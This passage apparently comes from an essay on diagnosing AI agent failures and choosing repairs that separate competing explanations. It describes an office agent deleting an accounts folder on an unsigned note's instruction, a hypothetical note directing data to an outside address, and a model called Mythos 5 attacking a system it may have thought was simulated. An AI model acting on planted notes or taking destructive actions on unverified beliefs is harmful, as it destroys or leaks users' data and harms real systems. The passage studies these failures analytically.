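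The reply is sound when the competing explanations predict the same result for every repair the developer might try, but in the warning example they don't. An engineer who has found only the EITHER and BOTH circuit, and wants the agent to stop asking, would disable those two gates. The agent would keep asking because of NOTE-ONLY and LOG-ONLY. The repair would fail even though the engineer's explanation correctly predicted every output of the original model.

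Two explanations fit the office agent's deletion, and each leads to a different repair. One is that the agent trusts unsigned notes, so the developer should train it to check who wrote them. The other is that it deletes folders without checking for a backup, so the developer should train it to look for one. Either repair would have saved the accounts. If each lowered the deletion rate on the incident prompt from 80% to 1%, replaying the incident would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

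The two explanations lead to different predictions about new cases. If a colleague signs a note that is honestly mistaken, an agent that only checks authorship will still delete the folder. If an unsigned note says to send the accounts to an outside address, an agent that only checks for backups will still send them. The developer can test both repairs on a few hundred cases of each kind, and can adopt both if neither is enough alone. This doesn't require deciding which explanation was true of the original run, but it does require predictions about cases outside the incident.

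The Mythos 5 attack presents the same choice. If the model attacked because it thought its target was a simulation, the obvious fix is to tell models plainly which systems are real. If it attacked because it was reckless when unsure, the fix is to train it to hold back until it knows. Evidence from replays favours plain labelling, but whoever writes the label has to know which systems are real, and the operators' prompt in that exercise was wrong about this.
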